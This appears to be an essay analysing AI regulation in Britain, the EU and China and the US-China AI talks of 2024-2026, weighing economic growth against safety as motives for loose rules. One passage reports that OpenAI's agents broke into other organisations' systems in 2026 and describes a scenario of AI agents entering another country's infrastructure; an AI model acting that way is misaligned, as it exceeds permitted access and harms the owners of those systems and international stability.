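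The Guardian reported in February 2025 that ministers had delayed Britain's AI bill, partly because they feared it would make the country less attractive to AI companies and partly to align with the Trump administration. That September, during Trump's state visit, American technology companies announced £31 billion of investment in Britain, about 1% of a year's GDP. The prospect of more such investment gives the government a reason not to regulate these companies.

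Britain has relied on testing instead. In 2025, it renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, and the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, said the institute would not decide "what counts as bias or discrimination". ORF Middle East, a research group, sees the change as a shift from the unintended faults of AI systems to outside threats. The new name matters less for catastrophic risks, because the institute kept testing advanced models for dangerous abilities, such as helping with cyberattacks. But companies give it access voluntarily, and it cannot stop them from releasing a model.

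### Growth, lobbying and American pressure

The Trump administration has pushed other governments to relax their technology rules. Kraus describes how it lobbied against the AI Act and prepared tariffs against countries whose digital taxes hurt American companies. He points out that France changed its mind in 2023, more than a year before Trump returned to office, so Trump cannot be the whole explanation. American pressure could still have contributed, because President Biden's State Department also criticised the draft act in 2023, warning that it would favour large companies over small ones.

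The Omnibus is a better test of whether European leaders mainly wanted to please Washington. If they had, they would be expected to weaken the rules for general-purpose models first, since these fall mostly on American companies. Instead, they kept those rules and postponed the ones that European businesses complained about most. That choice makes more sense if they wanted growth at home or were responding to European companies.

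Britain's missing bill is harder to interpret, because Britain wanted both to attract investment and to please Washington, and either motive could explain it. But Britain kept its tax on large digital companies in its May 2025 trade agreement with the United States, although American officials wanted the tax abolished. It raises about £800 million a year, and British ministers were apparently willing to annoy Washington to avoid losing that revenue.

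Lobbying is the hardest explanation to separate from growth. In July 2025, the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and Mistral, asked the EU to pause the AI Act for two years. The Commission publicly refused, then proposed a delay four months later. A leader who wants growth will listen to companies that promise it, so the same decision can be both a response to lobbying and a sincere attempt to raise incomes.

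A desire for growth and company lobbying should lead a government to different decisions when a company asks for something that would not help the wider economy. Bennett School's *The AI Arms Race and economic security* (2026) describes a possible case in Britain, where the government chose AI as an industry in which British companies should grow but also signalled that it would enforce competition rules less vigorously against the dominant technology companies. The essay argues that new British companies need that enforcement to enter the market. If so, lobbying or American support for the dominant companies explains the decision better than a desire for growth does.

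Governments outside Europe have moved in the same direction. Kraus mentions a Japanese law to promote AI and a South Korean one that some commentators found much friendlier to innovation than the EU's. These countries have different companies and lobbies, so a shared wish for growth is a reasonable explanation. But they also trade heavily with the United States and rely on it for defence, so their laws do not rule out American influence as a cause.

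The desire for growth probably explains part of the loosening, and France's actions in 2023 and the Omnibus are the best evidence. This motive is unusual because European leaders often compare themselves with others. Kraus quotes an observer of the 2025 Munich Security Conference who found Europeans worried that their regulations would leave them "further and further behind". European leaders may fear dependence on American and Chinese technology as much as lower incomes.

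Some leaders of countries outside the AI race want more regulation. Mark Carney, Canada's prime minister, called the lack of global AI governance an "enormous risk" in November 2026, according to Daily Sabah's *Trump says US against 'globalist regulation' of AI in any form*. But international limits on the most advanced systems would mainly bind companies in other countries, so Canada could support them without giving up much of its own growth.

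### China's rules

Chinese officials regularly pair development with security when they talk about AI. In Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026), a foreign ministry spokesman says China and the United States should "promote the development and improve the governance of AI". The Chinese word for security, *anquan*, also means safety. Officials use it for threats to the Communist Party's rule as well as for accidents, so a Chinese rule about AI security may not be about preventing catastrophe at all.

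In 2023, China softened its first rules for generative AI, the kind that produces text and images. The internet regulator's April draft required training data and output to be accurate, and gave developers three months to retrain any system that produced banned content. Seven agencies, including the state planning commission, issued the final version in July. Companies now had only to take effective measures to improve accuracy. The final version also dropped the three-month deadline, exempted systems not offered to the public, and added the principle that the state gives equal weight to development and security.

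The agencies still required chatbots to uphold "core socialist values" and companies to pass a security assessment before offering a chatbot to the Chinese public. China makes companies wait for approval before a release, which the White House has expressly declined to do. Chinese officials accepted this delay mainly to control political content. They will evidently slow companies down to address a danger they take seriously, in this case a danger to their own power.

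Both motives could explain the changes of 2023. The recovery from the Covid-19 lockdowns was disappointing, and youth unemployment reached 21.3% in June. ChatGPT had also shown how far behind Chinese companies were, and American chip controls threatened to keep them there. In *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (2025), Scott Singer and Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment find that Chinese leaders tend to tighten control over AI when they feel economically and technologically strong, and to relax it when they feel weak. In 2023, they had reason to feel weak in both respects. The legal scholar Angela Huyue Zhang thinks China's AI rules are more lenient than they look, and that the government uses them partly to signal to companies that it supports growth.

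In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that came close to the best American ones, while China's economy was still weak. If fear of falling behind had been the main reason for leniency, Chinese leaders should have felt freer to regulate, but they mostly stayed lenient. The government had listed a general AI law in its legislative plans for 2023 and 2024, but left it out of the 2025 plan. In August 2025, it published a plan called "AI Plus", which aims for AI agents and smart devices to reach more than 70% adoption by 2027 and 90% by 2030. This suggests that growth was the main reason for leniency, but the evidence is weak because China still lacked the best chips and its leaders may not have felt that they had caught up.

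Since then, China has most clearly tightened its rules on AI that imitates human companions. Draft rules from December 2025 would require companies to remind users to take a break after two hours, and to step in when users became dependent or talked about suicide. The final rules took effect on 15 July 2026, and the South China Morning Post reported that ByteDance and Alibaba would disable custom humanlike agents. The rules therefore led some companies to give up a product, but they do not limit how powerful a model may become, and companion apps contribute little to an economy of China's size.

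Chinese leaders do talk about larger dangers. *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), collects such statements, including a speech Xi Jinping gave in Shanghai in July 2026. MIRI wants governments to halt the development of superhuman AI, so it has a reason to look for hopeful signs. Daily Sabah quotes Xi asking that summer for more "laws and regulations, technological monitoring, early warning and emergency response systems". At Davos in January 2025, Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang compared safety to the brakes that let a driver accelerate with confidence. On this view, fast growth depends on safety, so pursuing safety may not mean sacrificing growth.

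China has not yet turned these concerns into binding limits. A government-backed framework from September 2025 lists loss of control and help with weapons among the risks of AI, but companies follow it voluntarily. China's legislature also amended the cybersecurity law, which from January 2026 calls for supporting AI research and monitoring AI's risks more closely.

### The talks between the United States and China

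American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* finds no major agreement in what either side published afterwards. That November, Biden and Xi agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. The two governments then went more than two years without another official dialogue on AI. Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, calls this gap remarkable, given how fast AI was developing and how many incidents it was causing. Xiao, of Tsinghua University in Beijing, argues for practical cooperation that does not require the two countries to stop competing.

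Trump and Xi agreed to resume the talks when they met in Beijing in May 2026. Fudan University's AI governance centre (2026) considers the long-term prospects for cooperation promising. But the new trade board appears to cover only "non-sensitive goods", according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing*. That leaves out the most valuable technologies, including AI, advanced chips and military technology.

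The leaders met again in Washington in September. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements, which describe a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with a meeting in November, and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The main difference is that the White House calls the technology "super intelligence", while the Chinese government still calls it AI. The governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

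The incident channel could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* describes a scenario from the researcher Christopher LaRoche in which AI agents from one country get into the other's sensitive infrastructure. This is now plausible, since OpenAI's agents broke into other organisations' systems in 2026. The government whose infrastructure was hit might think the intrusion was a deliberate attack, and it is unclear how the other government would convince it that it wasn't.

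Much depends on details the governments had not published. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, notes that nobody knew which incidents would qualify or what each side would have to disclose. The economic terms of the September summit were far more specific. *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) reports that China would import at least 10 million tonnes of American coal in 2027 and 2028, and that each country would lower tariffs on $30 billion of the other's goods.

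In Shenzhen on 19 November, Trump told leaders of Asian and Pacific countries that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. He met Xi later that day. The Chinese state newspaper Global Times reported that Xi asked for closer coordination to guard against the safety risks of AI and keep it under human control (*Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations*, 2026). Euronews presented the two leaders' approaches as opposites (*Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026).

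The next day, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced on television that the leaders had agreed on one limit, that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI and that AI should not take major military actions on its own. VOA, the US government's international broadcaster, reports that no written statement released after the talks included this agreement. The Global Times account doesn't mention it either. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how the agreement would work or how anyone would monitor it.

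| Date | Agreement | Likely cost to growth | Possible military cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Humans control decisions to use nuclear weapons | None | Small, since neither state is known to have planned otherwise |
| May 2026 | A government dialogue on AI | None | None |
| September 2026 | A channel for AI incidents | Almost none | Some loss of secrecy, depending on what each side must disclose |
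| November 2026 | Humans take part in major military decisions, by Bessent's account | Almost none | Slower decisions in war, if both sides kept to it strictly |

### Whether they accept only cheap limits

None of these agreements would noticeably slow economic growth, but the last could slow military decisions. Kitsch Liao, a China specialist at the Atlantic Council, told VOA that China's armed forces want AI to help them decide faster than their enemies. A strict rule would reduce that speed somewhat. But a commander who approves every machine recommendation within seconds is also "involved". Liao warns that commanders under pressure could come to rely on the machine unless the two governments define which decisions must stay with people.

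The pledge may also require little that the United States was not already doing. A 2012 Pentagon directive requires that commanders be able to exercise appropriate human judgment over the use of force by autonomous weapons. In September 2026, Pete Hegseth, who runs the Pentagon, announced a new command to expand the military's use of AI and drones, according to Frudd (2026), in *Bessent*. Bessent himself said that the agreement had "nothing to do with competition", and in the same interview he defended the new limits on China's access to rented chips.

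The US and China may have reached only thin agreements because of distrust or institutional gaps, so those agreements don't show that both governments refuse anything that would reduce growth. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* argues that the two countries could discuss limits on releasing models only after gradually building confidence. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* says that neither government has an institution that can test models, speak for the security services, negotiate abroad and reach the top leaders, so they might fail to produce an enforceable agreement even if both wanted one.

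Governments can also take easy steps before harder ones. The United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline in June 1963, the year after the Cuban missile crisis. They signed a treaty banning most nuclear tests that August, limited their missiles in 1972 and accepted inspections at missile sites in 1987. An observer who judged them by the hotline alone might have wrongly concluded that they would accept only measures that required no sacrifice.

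Trump's own remarks favour the growth explanation. Frudd reports that Trump told Fox News after the summit that he was open to "reasonable" AI rules, but "not if it's going to destroy trillions of dollars of value". Share prices had plunged after the elections two weeks earlier. Trump also claimed that the United States was leading "by a lot". That lead should have reassured him if he feared only China, so he probably had another concern. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution suggests that Trump's confidence made him more willing to hold talks at all, but still considers an arms-control treaty for AI very unlikely.

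Xi's support for cooperation does not show that China would give up more for safety. He has not limited AI development at home, and a joint slowdown could benefit the country that is behind. A binding limit on China's most advanced models, adopted before the United States adopted one, would be much better evidence.

A joint limit on training runs, with inspections of data centres, would be the strongest evidence against the view that the two governments accept only limits that cost their economies little. Weaker evidence may come sooner. Before the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent said he expected the two governments to exchange their best methods for testing advanced models before release. Sharing methods costs almost nothing, but an agreement to keep models that fail the tests off the market would cost companies revenue. The evidence would be stronger if either government enforced that agreement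 against one of its own leading companies while the other country's companies kept selling.
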